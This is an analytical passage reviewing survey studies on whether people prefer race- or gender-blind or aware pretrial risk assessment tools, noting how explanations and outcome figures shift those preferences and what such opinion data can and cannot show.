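Nyarko and colleagues tested how firmly people hold the view that risk scores should be blind. In July 2020 they surveyed 1,009 US adults, chosen to match the population by sex, age and ethnicity, and later 209 computer scientists and 249 practising lawyers. Participants chose between a blind and an aware tool for deciding whom to release before trial. The attribute was race for half of them and gender for the other half.

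Among members of the public who received no further information, 90% preferred the race-blind tool, including 76% who preferred it strongly, and 65% preferred the gender-blind tool. Another group first read a short passage giving some experts' case for the tool that takes race or gender into account. The version about race drew on Mayson's argument that earlier arrests are weaker evidence of risk for Black defendants, and the version about gender included the claim that a blind tool overestimates women's risk.

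The scale ran from −3 (strong preference for the blind tool) to 3 (strong preference for the aware one). The percentages for race imply an average of about −2.2 without the passage. With it, the averages for both race and gender were close to zero, so people were roughly evenly divided. Computer scientists and lawyers shifted by similar amounts. The exact size of the shift is uncertain, because each average for the public comes from only about 60 people, and the result for gender was barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.048).

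A third group saw numbers instead of an argument. The blind tool would release half of all Black defendants, and the aware tool would release between 30% and 70% of them, depending on the version. Support for the aware tool rose with the share of Black defendants it would release. People who learned that it would release fewer Black defendants answered almost exactly like those who were given no information, which suggests that many already assumed that using race would hurt Black defendants.

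Nyarko and colleagues conclude that many people value blindness as a way to protect disadvantaged groups, not as an absolute rule. They may also care about accuracy. Even when the aware tool would release 70% of Black defendants, it had less support than it did after people read the passage. Many of those who chose it after reading the passage said it would predict better, and almost none clearly said they wanted to release more Black defendants.

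Earlier surveys also found that support depends on the consequences. In one study that Nyarko and colleagues describe, 21% of 100 online workers thought it fair to use race in pretrial risk scores, but 42% thought so if doing so made the scores more accurate. For gender, the figures were 26% and 55%. In another study, people generally preferred a blind tool even when it was less accurate for one race, but they were divided when the aware tool would equalise false positive rates. For *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems*, Cheng, Bullock and colleagues (2021) interviewed 12 parents and social workers, too few to represent either group. The interviewees slightly preferred equal error rates to leaving sensitive attributes out.

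The passage about race presented only one side. People who accepted the aware tool because they had read that passage might reject a tool that raised Black defendants' scores. In New York, using each defendant's race would probably have raised those scores.

Surveys like these can show whether voters would tolerate an aware model, but they can't settle whether using one is wrong, because most people might be mistaken. Someone may also think that classification wrongs people but accept it to keep low-risk defendants out of jail, because they consider needless detention a greater wrong.

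Public opinion bears more directly on the argument about stigma, because if racial classification is insulting by convention, what people take it to mean is part of the evidence. The strong initial preference for race-blind tools suggests that such a convention exists, and the effect of two paragraphs of explanation suggests that it can change. But the most relevant opinions are those of the people a model would classify, and a sample that matches the US population includes few Black defendants.
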